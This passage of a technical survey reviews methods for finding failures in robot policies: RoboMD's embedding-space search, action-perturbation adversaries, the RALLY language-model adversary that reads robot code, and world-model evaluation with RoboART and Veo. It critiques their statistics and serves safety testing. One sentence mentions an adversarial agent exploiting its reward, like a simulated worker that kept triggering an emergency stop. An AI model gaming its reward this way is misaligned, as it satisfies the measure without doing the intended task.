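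Goel and colleagues name three limits of GRT. The deformation needs a clean, closed mesh, but scans of real objects often have holes that must be repaired first. Isaac Gym only approximates contact and friction, so the close match between simulated and physical results for the plugs may not extend to other tasks. GRT finds shapes that cause failures but doesn't explain why they do. In the paper's examples, the robot gripped the screwdriver in a bad place, the bottle slipped, and the plug rotated between the fingers when it touched the socket. A person still has to trace each failure to a particular feature of the shape.

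## Adversaries that learn or reason about the policy

CMA-ES and the shape search in GRT fix the whole scene before a rollout begins, and each new search starts without knowledge from earlier ones. A trained agent used as the searcher can store what it has learned in its network weights and apply it to scenes it has never tried. It can also build a scene in several steps. A policy may succeed with either a black table or half the usual light but fail with both. With 21 possible changes, there are 1,330 combinations of three, and running each four times would take 5,320 rollouts. An agent that has learned that darkness usually causes failures can try the dark scenes first.

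An agent can also act during the rollout. If a search may disturb all seven numbers of every action in a 100-step rollout, CMA-ES has to optimise 700 numbers, and the result fits only one initial state. A trained adversary is a function from the current situation to seven numbers, so it can time a disturbance for when the gripper is about to close, and it works from any initial state.

Gaining these advantages takes training time. The agent may also learn to exploit its reward, like the simulated factory worker who kept triggering the emergency stop instead of colliding with the robot.

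### RoboMD: a map made from labelled rollouts

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) train an agent that searches for failures without running the robot. (ICLR accepted the work in 2026 under the title *Uncovering Robot Vulnerabilities through Semantic Potential Fields*.) Before the search, they run the target policy under conditions they expect to be revealing, such as a red table, a smaller cube or dim light, and label each rollout as a success or a failure.

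A neural network then converts each labelled rollout into an embedding, a point with 512 coordinates. Its inputs are the camera image and a short text that names the change, such as "Change the can color to red". The image part comes from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the text part from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. The network learns to predict the label, and a second training objective arranges the points:

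$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j}\left[\mathbf{1}_{y_i = y_j}\, d_{ij} + \mathbf{1}_{y_i \neq y_j}\max(0,\, m - d_{ij})\right].$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of rollout $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the points for rollouts $i$ and $j$. The loss pulls rollouts with the same outcome together and pushes a success and a failure apart until they are a distance $m$ apart. With $m = 1$, a success and a failure 0.3 apart add 0.7 to the loss, and a pair 1.2 apart adds nothing.

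On its own, this objective would pull all failures to a single point, whatever caused them. The text descriptions help prevent that. In an ablation, the embedding clearly separated the different changes only when the network had both the text and the second objective.

One check tested a cube-picking policy under a red light at five strengths. The policy failed at the two strongest settings and succeeded at the other three. As the light weakened, the embedding moved steadily in one direction, with its largest jump where the policy went from failing to succeeding. A useful embedding should behave this way, although five rollouts are a small sample.

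### The agent that moves through the map

The search agent learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At each step it picks a point in the map. The program finds the nearest labelled rollout and assumes that the policy would have the same outcome at the chosen point. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{K_{\text{failure}}}{1 + d} - 5\,N(a) & \text{if the nearest rollout failed,}\\[2ex] -\dfrac{K_{\text{success}}}{T(1 + d)} & \text{if it succeeded,}\end{cases}$$

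where $K_{\text{failure}}$ and $K_{\text{success}}$ are positive constants, $d$ is a penalty that grows with the distance from the labelled points, $T$ is the maximum number of steps, and $N(a)$ counts how often the agent has just repeated the same choice. The episode restarts after a failure. Every success on the way costs the agent something, so the shortest route to a failure pays best.

The distance term is meant to keep the agent near the labelled data. It does so among failures, but among successes it encourages the agent to move away, because the penalty shrinks with distance from that data.

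After training, the agent outputs a Gaussian distribution over the map. To compare two conditions, the tester embeds both and checks which has the higher density. This also works for conditions the robot has never run in, as long as the tester can supply an image and a description. The distance to the nearest labelled point indicates how far to trust the answer.

If the tester has a list of possible changes, the agent can choose from the list instead of moving through the map. It applies changes one after another, for example a black table, then half the light, then a different table size, until the policy fails.

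The paper's proofs don't quite cover its method. The proof that the map speeds up learning without changing which search strategy is best relies on a theorem about potentials that are single numbers, but the potential here is a vector with 512 entries. The proof that the agent concentrates on the border between success and failure assumes a reward for visiting uncertain points, which the formula above doesn't contain.

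A more basic limit is that the agent gets no new information about the policy while it trains in the map, because every outcome it sees is copied from a label collected beforehand. It can guess that a dark red table is bad because dark tables and red tables were bad, but more training won't reveal a weakness that none of the labelled rollouts comes near.

### How well RoboMD ranks conditions

The main test is to pick the riskier case in each of 500 pairs, where one case succeeded and the other failed. Random guessing would be right half the time. Sagar and colleagues compared PPO with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms (A2C and SAC), vision-language models and two small image classifiers. The vision-language models were given videos of both cases and had to pick the one more likely to succeed.

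| Method | Lift | Square nut | Pick and place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMD with PPO | 82.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| RoboMD with A2C | 74.2% | 79.0% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| RoboMD with SAC | 51.2% | 54.6% | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 57.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 36.4% | 37.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0% | 24.6% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
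| Small convolutional network | 46.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 50.7% |
| Reduced ResNet-18 | 49.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 48.3% |

(The averages here follow from the three task columns. The paper prints 33.3% for GPT-4o, which doesn't match its row.)

The vision-language models' scores are oddly low. Qwen2-VL scored 25% on the square-nut task, where guessing would score about 50%. Either the model tended to choose the failing video, or the scoring counted unusable answers as wrong. All three models are at least two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

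The table has no row for the embedding network's own classifier, which predicts success or failure and would be a more telling comparison. If that classifier ranks the pairs as well as the agent does, the reinforcement learning adds nothing. Comparing the agent with the two small image classifiers doesn't test this, because they lack both the pretraining and the text.

RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 88% across five kinds of policy and four simulated tasks. Sagar and colleagues also ran the version with a fixed list of changes against three VLAs, including π0, and counted one or two failure modes for each, compared with three to six for smaller policies. These counts come from the agent's own choices, however, so a low count could also mean that the agent settled early on one failure.

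The abstract claims "up to 23% more unique vulnerabilities" than vision-language baselines. The comparison above measures ranking accuracy, not the number of distinct failures.

### Untested conditions, a physical arm and fine-tuning

In the physical test, a UR5e arm handled a loaf of bread, a red cube, a milk carton and a can of Sprite. RoboMD's training data covered all of them except the bread. RoboMD ranked the four objects by risk in the correct order. Since it already had data on the other three, the only real prediction was the bread's place in the ranking, which a random guess would get right one time in four.

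In the equivalent simulated test, RoboMD had to rank an unseen black table by risk against a red table and green lighting. The two tables were equally risky and the lighting less so, so two of the three possible positions for the black table counted as correct. RoboMD was right on all four tasks, but guessing would achieve that about one time in five. A broader test with 21 unseen changes gave accuracies between 61% and 80%, depending on the task. With 21 conditions, the 95% interval around 61% is about 41% to 79%, so the weakest result could be luck.

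The fine-tuning result is stronger. A policy that lifts a cube scored 67.9% before retraining and 92.8% after retraining on 1.29 gigabytes of data from the failures that RoboMD ranked highest. Retraining on the same amount of data from three other failures gave 75.4%, and retraining on 9 gigabytes from all known failures gave 85.5%.

Choosing the right failures seems to matter more than collecting many. But the results vary widely. Retraining on five failures gave 81.3%, while retraining on six gave 64.8%, which is worse than no retraining. Several runs per setting would show how much of RoboMD's lead comes from the failures it chooses.

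### Disturbing the arm while it works

The adversary of Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, leaves the scene alone and interferes with the robot's motion. At every step, the target policy $\pi$ proposes an action for the current state $s$, and the adversary adds a small disturbance:

$$a = \pi(s) + \delta(s), \qquad |\delta_j| \le \epsilon_j \text{ for every coordinate } j.$$

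The adversary learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), which jointly trains an actor that chooses the disturbance and a critic that predicts the total reward following an action. The adversary receives −1 if the policy succeeds in a rollout and 0 otherwise. It gets no partial reward for nearly causing a failure, although discounting makes the penalty slightly smaller when the policy succeeds later in the rollout.

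Breaking a policy this way is easier to learn than fixing it, because more disturbances spoil a grasp than rescue one. Ciftci and colleagues tested this with an agent that added small corrections to the policy's actions. On a cube-stacking task, with 100,000 simulator steps, the corrected policy failed in every rollout. Retraining the policy with information from an adversary given the same number of steps raised its success rate from 68% to 85%.

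That information is a score for each moment of a human demonstration. If $a_E$ is the action that the demonstrator took in state $s$ and $\bar{Q}$ is the critic's prediction, the score is

$$\Delta Q(s) = \bar{Q}(s,\, a_E + \delta(s)) - \bar{Q}(s,\, a_E).$$

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the rollout would succeed 90% of the time after the demonstrated action and 40% of the time after the disturbed one. The critic's values are then −0.9 and −0.4, and the score is 0.5. A score near zero means the robot can recover from a small error at that moment. The critic's values include the effect of the adversary continuing to disturb the arm, so the score doesn't exactly measure the effect of a single disturbance.

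### The critical moments come just before contact

In the cube-stacking task, the score peaks while the gripper lines up with the cube before closing and again while it lines up the cube for release. In a task with a hammer and a nail, it peaks as the gripper approaches the handle. The gripper hasn't touched the hammer yet, and a person watching for trouble might not look there. The score is low during long reaching movements.

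Ciftci and colleagues tested whether these moments matter more by comparing attacks at only the highest-scoring steps with attacks at the same number of random steps. The table shows the drop in success rate, in percentage points, with 100 rollouts per condition.

| | Stack cube | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps disturbed | 5% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Adversary, highest-scoring steps | 13 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
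| Adversary, random steps | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Random noise, highest-scoring steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For three of the four tasks, the difference between the highest-scoring and random steps could be due to chance. Averaged over all four, the difference is 10.5 points, about three standard errors, so the scores are informative. The last row shows that the direction of the error matters as well as its timing.

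Actions in these tasks range from −1 to 1, and in the cube-stacking task the adversary could perturb each coordinate by at most 0.005. Random noise of that size at every step cut the policy's success rate from 72% to 24%, and noise of 0.02 cut it to zero. Breaking such a policy therefore doesn't require a trained adversary, but the adversary identifies the moments when the policy is weak.

Ciftci and colleagues used the scores to retrain the policies with more weight on critical moments. The average success rate over the four tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. Cube stacking improved from 68% to 91% and hammering from 61% to 83%, but peg insertion, where the policy was already fairly accurate at the critical moments, did not improve. The method can't teach a movement that is absent from the demonstrations.

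### From a million simulator steps to 50 real rollouts

Training the adversary took 100,000 simulator steps for the faucet, 200,000 for the cubes, 500,000 for the hammer and one million for the peg. If each rollout lasted 200 steps, for example, that would be 500 to 5,000 rollouts to train an adversary for one policy on one task. By comparison, Q-DEG's whole search over scenes took 3,200 rollouts per policy.

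Stopping the adversary's training early is risky. An adversary from halfway through training worked as well as the final one on the hammer task. On the other three tasks, it did no more damage at its highest-scoring steps than the final adversary did at random steps.

The physical experiment used far fewer rollouts. A Franka arm ran π0.5, which the team had fine-tuned to stack cubes and to hang a roll of tape on a hook. The adversary trained directly on the robot, with 50 rollouts for the cubes and 150 for the tape, and could shift the gripper by at most 7 millimetres per coordinate. Training was easier because it started with the human demonstrations already in memory, and because the adversary received π0.5's internal summary of the images and the instruction, so it didn't have to learn to interpret images itself.

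Retraining with the resulting scores raised the number of successes in 25 trials from 14 to 19 for the cubes and from 14 to 22 for the tape. Only the gain for the tape is statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.23 for the cubes). This is indirect evidence that 50 to 150 rollouts were enough. Repeating the experiment in the table on the physical arm would be a more direct check.

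The scores can also grade demonstrations. In one successful cube-stacking demonstration with a high average score, the upper cube ended up balanced on the edge of the lower one, while in a low-scoring demonstration it ended up in the middle.

### An adversary that reads the robot's program

A neural-network policy offers an adversary little to read. Some robots, however, run programs written by a language model, which call tools for finding objects and moving the arm. RALLY, the system in Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, tests such programs with two language-model agents. Alice reads the program and the records of its rollouts and proposes scenes in which it may fail. Bob repairs the program. Once the process ends, the program runs on the robot unchanged, with no further calls to the language model to write or revise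 it. (In a second mode, Alice proposes related tasks instead, to make the program more general.)

Alice can move the camera, change the light, recolour or resize objects, add new ones and alter the starting positions. Alice can also schedule a change for the middle of the rollout, such as sliding the plate away as the gripper nears the bowl. The task's goal must stay the same. There are at most eight cycles. In each one, Alice can run the program up to 48 times to try out ideas, then submits up to three ranked proposals.

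### The rules for admitting a scene

RALLY runs the current program on three instances of each proposal and admits the highest-ranked proposal for which the program succeeds on at most 60% of them. The program must therefore fail on at least two of the three.

A change during the rollout must meet a further condition, which is that the program succeeds on all the same instances without the change. Otherwise, Alice could get credit for moving a plate in a scene that was already too dark for the program.

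Because three runs can mislead, RALLY measures the starting success rate $s_0$ on instances that the admission test didn't use. Two cycles later it measures the success rate again, as $s_{\text{end}}$, and gives the proposal the score

$$U = (1 - s_0)\,\max(0,\, s_{\text{end}} - s_0).$$

A scene where the program goes from never succeeding to always succeeding scores 1, and a scene where its success rate rises from 40% to 100% scores 0.36. An impossible scene scores 0, because no repair can help. Alice sees the scores of earlier proposals when choosing new ones. If two scenes with the same type of change score close to 0 and Bob's best attempts at them fail, Alice can't use that type again.

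RALLY handles the feasibility problem differently from Q-DEG, which discards every scene in which all four rollouts fail. RALLY can keep a scene where the program always fails, and a successful repair then proves that the task was possible. However, Bob may waste attempts on scenes that no program could handle.

Bob's repaired version replaces the old one only if it succeeds on at least four of five instances of the new scene, does better on that scene than the old version, and does not start failing on any of the original or earlier scenes that RALLY checks.

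### From a blurred camera to a faulty line of code

In one case, the program had to put a can of tomato sauce in a basket, and it succeeded in all five original scenes. It could handle a blurred front camera by relying on the wrist camera, and a moved basket by looking again before letting go of the can. Alice proposed combining strong blur with a basket that slides 10 centimetres diagonally during the rollout. The program succeeded in all three trials with the blur alone, but failed in all three when the basket also moved.

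The robot grasped the can. The first view from its wrist camera showed only part of the basket, so the program recorded a width of 23.4 centimetres. After the basket had moved, a fuller view gave a width of 31.4 centimetres and the correct new position. But the program rejected any new measurement more than 25% larger than the first, to avoid mistaking another object for the basket. The new width was 34% larger, so the program discarded the correct position and released the can over the old one.

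Bob raised the limit to 80%, allowed larger position corrections and let the program look twice. The new version succeeded in all five instances of the scene and still passed the earlier checks. With the looser limit, the program can more easily accept a wrong object, so the remaining checks on minimum size and rim height have to catch that.

The published excerpt of Alice's reasoning mentions the blur and the outdated position but not the 25% rule. Alice learned which combination to try from reading the code, and the failed rollouts then led to the faulty line.

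### Does reading the code help?

Yoo and colleagues compared Alice with other ways of proposing scenes on 12 LIBERO tasks, all starting from the same programs. SFL picks random scenes that the program solves about half the time. Eurekaverse uses a language model to evolve scenes based only on success rates. A restricted version of Alice is given the rollout records but not the code. The first column of figures gives the share of first-round proposals that made the program fail in at least two of three runs. The second gives the change in success rate after all repairs, measured on three separate sets of altered LIBERO scenes.

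| Source of the scenes | Proposals causing at least two failures | Later success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.8% | −0.3 |
| SFL | 15.8% | −1.3 |
| Eurekaverse | 0.0% | −0.4 |
| Alice without the code | 26.4% | +2.5 |
| Alice with the code | 56.0% | +14.8 |

The random method changes one thing at a time, while Alice can combine changes, as in the basket example, so part of Alice's advantage may come from harsher scenes. The two versions of Alice have the same tools and budgets, so comparing them better isolates the effect of access to the code. That access doubled the share of useful proposals and accounted for most of the gain in robustness.

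Using a stronger model as the programmer did not make up for removing the adversarial search. On 30 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as both the programmer and the adversary, Alice, reached a success rate of 82.6% on the altered scenes. The stronger Claude Fable 5.2 reached 71.1% without Alice, even though it was given written advice on which changes to expect. The API cost per task was $7.62 for the Sonnet pair and $22.82 for Fable.

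The team then took programs refined only in simulation and ran them on a physical Franka arm, with 20 trials per condition. The original programs had been through Bob's ordinary debugging but not the cycles with Alice.

| Task and condition | Without Alice | With Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a box | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with the can hidden from the main camera | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
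| The same, with the box moving during the rollout | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Replace a strawberry in a drawer with a can | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| The same, with the main camera's view partly blocked | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| The same, with the can moving during the rollout | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, even though a result such as 14 of 20 has a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. They show that these weaknesses and their repairs carry over from the simulator to a real robot. They are weaker evidence of how much Alice contributes in general, because each row compares a single pair of programs, and the programs without Alice already failed in most of the unmodified trials. The hidden object and the moving target are kinds of change that Alice can propose, so the tests don't cover entirely new kinds.

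### Choosing between the three adversaries

| | Sagar and colleagues | Ciftci and colleagues | Yoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the policy | Images and outcomes of rollouts | States and actions; for π0.5 also an internal summary | Source code and records of rollouts |
| Rollouts | A labelled set beforehand, none during the search | 100,000 to 1 million simulator steps, or 50 to 150 physical rollouts | Up to 384 per task for Alice's trials, plus admission tests and repairs |
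| Result | A ranking of conditions by risk | The critical moments and the harmful disturbances | A failing scene, a suspected weakness in the code and often a repair |

RoboMD needs the least access to the policy because it uses only recorded outcomes, and it suits a laboratory that already has many labelled rollouts. Training takes about 12 hours per task on one high-end graphics card. The ranking shows that a black table is risky but not why, and an engineer still has to run the robot to confirm it. Retraining the policy also makes the labels out of date, so a tester can reuse less of what the agent learned.

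The action adversary shows more about how a failure happens. If the score peaks while the gripper lines up with a handle, an obvious remedy is more demonstrations of that movement. But the adversary doesn't identify which scenes would cause such an error in practice, because a 5-millimetre misalignment could come from a shifted camera, a worn joint or an unfamiliar mug.

RALLY gives the most specific diagnosis, and its search needs few rollouts because Alice can rule out many ideas by reading the policy's code. This requires a policy whose decisions are written as a program. π0.5 has billions of weights and no line that an agent could identify as faulty. For VLAs, the closest equivalent is Alice without the code, and about a quarter of the proposals made that way caused repeated failures. Even when the policy is a program, the tools it uses to recognise objects are usually neural networks,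 which Bob can't repair. If the recognition tool mistakes one can for another, the program has to work around the error, for example by checking the object's height.

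## Predicting failures from edited images and generated video

Nearly all the searches described so far run the policy in a simulator or on a robot. Either way, it is hard to test how a policy will behave in one particular kitchen or warehouse. Physical rollouts take a lot of labour and, as Jain, Zhang and colleagues note, are hard to reproduce. Some are also dangerous, such as checking whether a robot keeps its gripper away from a person's hand. A simulator removes the danger, but someone has to model the objects in the room and make the rendered images resemble the camera's. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) says this can take months for a policy that relies on colour images. The work may get faster, since World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns one physical task into many simulated worlds.

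Starting from images that the robot's cameras have already recorded takes less work. A generative model can alter them to show a red tablecloth or a stranger at the table. Majumdar and colleagues edit only the first image of a rollout and use it to estimate how often the policy will succeed. Later studies generate a video of the whole rollout.

### RoboART: edit the image, then measure how unfamiliar it looks

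Majumdar and colleagues trained a grasping policy on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many positions. In tests on the robot, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference, the reverse of what one might expect. Their method, RoboART, is meant to predict such results without running the robot in the changed conditions.

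It begins with images from the start of ordinary rollouts. For each condition on a list, such as blue light, the image generator Imagen 3 follows a written instruction to make four edited versions of each image. A vision-language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) then picks the best version, or rejects all four if none shows the change properly.

RoboART next measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. The policy converts every observation into an embedding, from which it generates its actions. RoboART compares the edited image's embedding with those of ordinary training images and averages the cosine distance to the $k$ closest ones. (The cosine distance is 0 for two embeddings that point in the same direction.) An image whose average exceeds a threshold $\tau$ counts as an anomaly. If $\alpha_f$ is the share of anomalies among the edited images for condition $f$, the predicted success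 rate is

$$\hat R_f = 1 - \alpha_f.$$

This requires no labelled failures, unlike RoboMD's learned embedding.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

The prediction depends heavily on $\tau$. RoboART sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a set of scores into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. It takes $n$ ordinary images that the policy did not train on and computes their anomaly scores. If $R_{\text{nom}}$ is the policy's measured success rate under nominal conditions, the threshold is

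$$\tau = s_{(j)}, \qquad j = \lceil (n+1)\,R_{\text{nom}} \rceil,$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest of the $n$ scores.

Suppose a policy succeeds 65% of the time and there are nine such images, with scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.21. Then $(9+1) \times 0.65 = 6.5$, which rounds up to 7, so $\tau$ is the seventh smallest score, 0.12. A tenth ordinary image is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It exceeds $\tau$ only if it ranks in the top three, so RoboART has a 30% chance of flagging it, which is within the permitted 35%. Suppose ten images edited to show blue light score 0.07, 0.10, 0.11, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.19, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30. Seven of them exceed 0.12, so the predicted success rate under blue light is 30%.

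The guarantee covers only ordinary images. The calibration does not show that an unfamiliar image leads to a failed rollout, and Majumdar and colleagues treat this link as a hypothesis to test on the robot. Even under nominal conditions, the rule flags about 35% of images because the policy fails in 35% of rollouts, but the flagged images may not come from the rollouts that fail.

The rule would also work poorly for a policy as reliable as π0.5 is on LIBERO. The study used 70 images for one of its policies. With that many images and a success rate of 98.4%, $\tau$ would be the highest of the 70 scores, so one odd image could determine every prediction. At success rates above 98.6%, $j$ exceeds 70 and the formula gives no threshold.

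### Twelve conditions and more than 500 physical trials

The hardware test used one arm of a two-armed Kuka robot and two diffusion policies, each with a nominal success rate of about 65% in 30 trials. The hybrid policy uses a conventional motion planner for long movements and generates only the motion near objects, while the plain policy generates all the motion. The twelve conditions were red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue table surface; a black bin, white bin, laptop or candle among the objects; a person near the table; and a changed table height. Majumdar and colleagues made 100 edited images for each condition, then recreated the condition physically and ran each policy at least 20 times.

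| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured success | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average gap between predicted and measured success | 10 points | 19 points |

Some of the gap comes from noise in the physical trials. With 20 trials, even a perfect prediction would miss the measured rate by up to 9 percentage points on average, so the hybrid policy's gap of 10 points is close to the best possible. A gap of 19 points, averaged over twelve conditions, is about twice what noise can explain. Majumdar and colleagues describe it as roughly within the noise, which would be fair for a single condition.

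The results also depend on two settings, $k$ and the number of training images in the comparison. Across the combinations tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the plain one. The reported settings differ between the policies, and a tester without physical results would not know which to use.

Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the edited images with about 20 real ones per condition. The average gap was 20 points for the hybrid policy and 21 for the plain one, so real images did not improve the predictions. Having fewer images adds noise, but the result suggests that much of the error comes from equating unfamiliarity with failure. For the plain policy, the usual threshold flagged most images in the changed conditions, so the team recalculated it as if the nominal success rate were 80%.

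The edits are imperfect. Adding coloured light to an image leaves the shadows unchanged, and RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object may have a different shape in each. RoboART also cannot detect a change that no camera shows, such as a heavier can. It works through a fixed list of conditions, so it is not a search in the usual sense. Majumdar and colleagues suggest extending the list in rounds, adding conditions similar to the worst ones found so far.

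### Collecting demonstrations in the predicted weak spots

A ranking of conditions helps a developer decide where to collect more data. For the hybrid policy, RoboART predicted the lowest success under blue light, on a blue table and at the changed table height. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of these conditions, which took roughly an hour per condition. They then trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old and 20% new data.

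Success in the three conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under the other light and table colours, which had no new data, and it improved under nominal conditions. The large factors partly reflect low starting points, since a sevenfold gain is possible only from a success rate below about 14%. The experiment lacks a comparison with 300 new demonstrations from conditions that RoboART rated as harmless, so it shows that varied data helped this policy a great deal, but not how much the predictions contributed.

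### Replacing the scene with a video model

RoboART uses only the first moment of a rollout, so it cannot distinguish a slipped grasp from a wrong choice of object. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues (2025) generate the rest of the rollout with a version of Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, that was further trained on robot recordings.

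In each round, the policy receives images from four cameras and returns one second of arm motion. The video model, a type researchers call a world model, then receives the current images and the planned robot poses, and generates the frames that the cameras would record. The policy bases its next action on those frames, and the loop continues for eight seconds. The video model doesn't calculate forces or weights as a simulator would, so whether the banana rises with the gripper depends on what the model learned from other videos.

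An image editor creates an unusual test scene by changing the overhead picture to match a written description, for example by adding a pink brush to a table with a banana on it. The policy's instruction then names the brush instead of the banana. A second version of Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras. This addresses the inconsistency between RoboART's separately edited images. People watch the finished videos and score each as a success or a failure.

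### How well the Veo predictions matched the robot

Choromanski and colleagues compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. They tested eight checkpoints (saved versions) of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that predates Google DeepMind's current Gemini Robotics 2 family (Google DeepMind, 2026). Under nominal conditions, the tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions containing typing errors or written in another language. The video model ranked the eight checkpoints accurately but underestimated their success rates.

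To test the predictions for changed conditions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables, adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. For the strongest checkpoint, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and measured success was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, two unrelated sets of numbers would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about one time in seven.

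The second measure in the study, MMRV (mean maximum rank violation), counts ranking errors by how much they matter:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ \left|R_i - R_j\right|\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the wrong order}\right],$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy or condition $i$. Suppose three conditions have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 50%, and the prediction swaps the last two. Each of those two contributes 0.1, so the MMRV is $0.2/3 \approx 0.07$. The study's value for the four kinds of change was 0.06, which is therefore a small error. Neither measure detects a constant bias. Predictions at exactly half the real success rates would have a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0.

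The videos also showed why the policy sometimes failed. When told to put the pink brush in the bowl, it moved toward the more familiar banana. A developer could respond by collecting demonstrations with unfamiliar objects.

### Looking for unsafe behaviour in generated scenes

Choromanski and colleagues also used the system to look for unsafe acts that would be hard to test physically. They generated pairs of a scene and an instruction, then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those where the scene contained a hazard, the safe choice depended on both the picture and the instruction, and something was ambiguous, such as which of two bottles to pick up. This excludes instructions that are dangerous as written, which a separate filter could reject without running the policy.

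In one generated video, the policy was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and moved the gripper to the block, touching a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved as predicted. These cases show that generated video can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone is put at risk. But two examples don't establish how many of the predicted unsafe acts would be false alarms or how many real ones the videos would miss.

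### Higher correlations in 2026, and easier tests

Several later papers report closer agreement between world models and physical robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) trains its model on data from robots that interact with objects on their own. It compares 20 real with 50 generated rollouts per policy and finds a correlation of 0.88. The generated failures also had roughly the same mix of types as the real ones. *ProWorld* (2026) returns the robot's joint state to the policy along with the images and includes failed actions in its training data. It reports a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks.

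*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983, for six policies from the RoboArena comparison, with 90 real sessions each. With only six policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The test was also easier than the one with Veo, because the world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions instead of generating images for the policy to react to. If a robot had missed a cup and reached for it again, the recorded actions would already contain the second attempt. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) calls agreement in a closed loop, where the policy reacts to generated images, a stricter standard than accurate replay of recorded actions.

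Pooling tasks can also raise a correlation, because a model that only predicts which tasks are hard will still match much of the variation in results. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing five policies within each of 20 tasks in the simulator RoboTwin, then averaging over the tasks. The best of seven world models reached a correlation of 0.60, and the other six scored 0.26 or less. Rerunning the simulator gave 0.94, so chance differences between rollouts cannot explain the low scores.

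### When the generated contact is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that the success of a grasp can depend on a few millimetres of contact, which a video model may get wrong even when the rest of the video looks right. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Small objects are hard for their model, and in one generated video a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

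*WorldOracle* (2026) tests seven world models against recordings of real robots, including failed attempts. O'Shei's *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (2026) reports that in one case the real arm missed a piece of fruit, but the generated arm lifted it. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object it handled. *PiL-World* (2026) finds that the wrist camera's view remains difficult to predict at close range, where the gripper hides the object.

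This helps explain why the two safety predictions matched what happened on the robot. Whether the gripper reaches a person's hand depends on the arm's path, which these models predict fairly well. They predict contact badly, and contact determines whether a wet glass slips.

In most of the newer models, errors in contact turn failures into successes more often than the reverse, which does more harm than errors split equally between the two. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a model that was given a written statement that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but still generated a successful lift. A likely cause is that the models learn mainly from successful demonstrations, in which the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes. *GroundedDream* (2026) finds that two world models overestimate success most for the weakest policies, which makes good and bad policies look more alike. *Persistent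 Robot World Models* (2026) also reports generated tasks that are easier than the real ones. Veo's success rates, by contrast, were too low, so no single correction fits every model.

Training on failures reduces the bias. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful demonstrations and changed the actions, for example by opening the gripper too early. They ran the altered actions to see which ones failed, and trained existing world models on the results. One model predicts a value for each action sequence. It gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the failed sequences in LIBERO-Goal before this training, and to 30% afterward. Before the training, its values distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. Afterward, when one failed and one successful sequence are picked at random, the model gives the successful one the higher value about 74% of the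 time.

Some of the improvement came from a greater tendency to rate any sequence as a failure, since the share of successful sequences that the model rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On a physical Franka arm, the predicted outcome of a failed action looked more like success in 27 of 30 cases after ordinary further training, and in 10 of 30 after training with the failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar gain when measured against a simulator, where training on alternative actions reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

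### Predicting an average drop and finding a failing state

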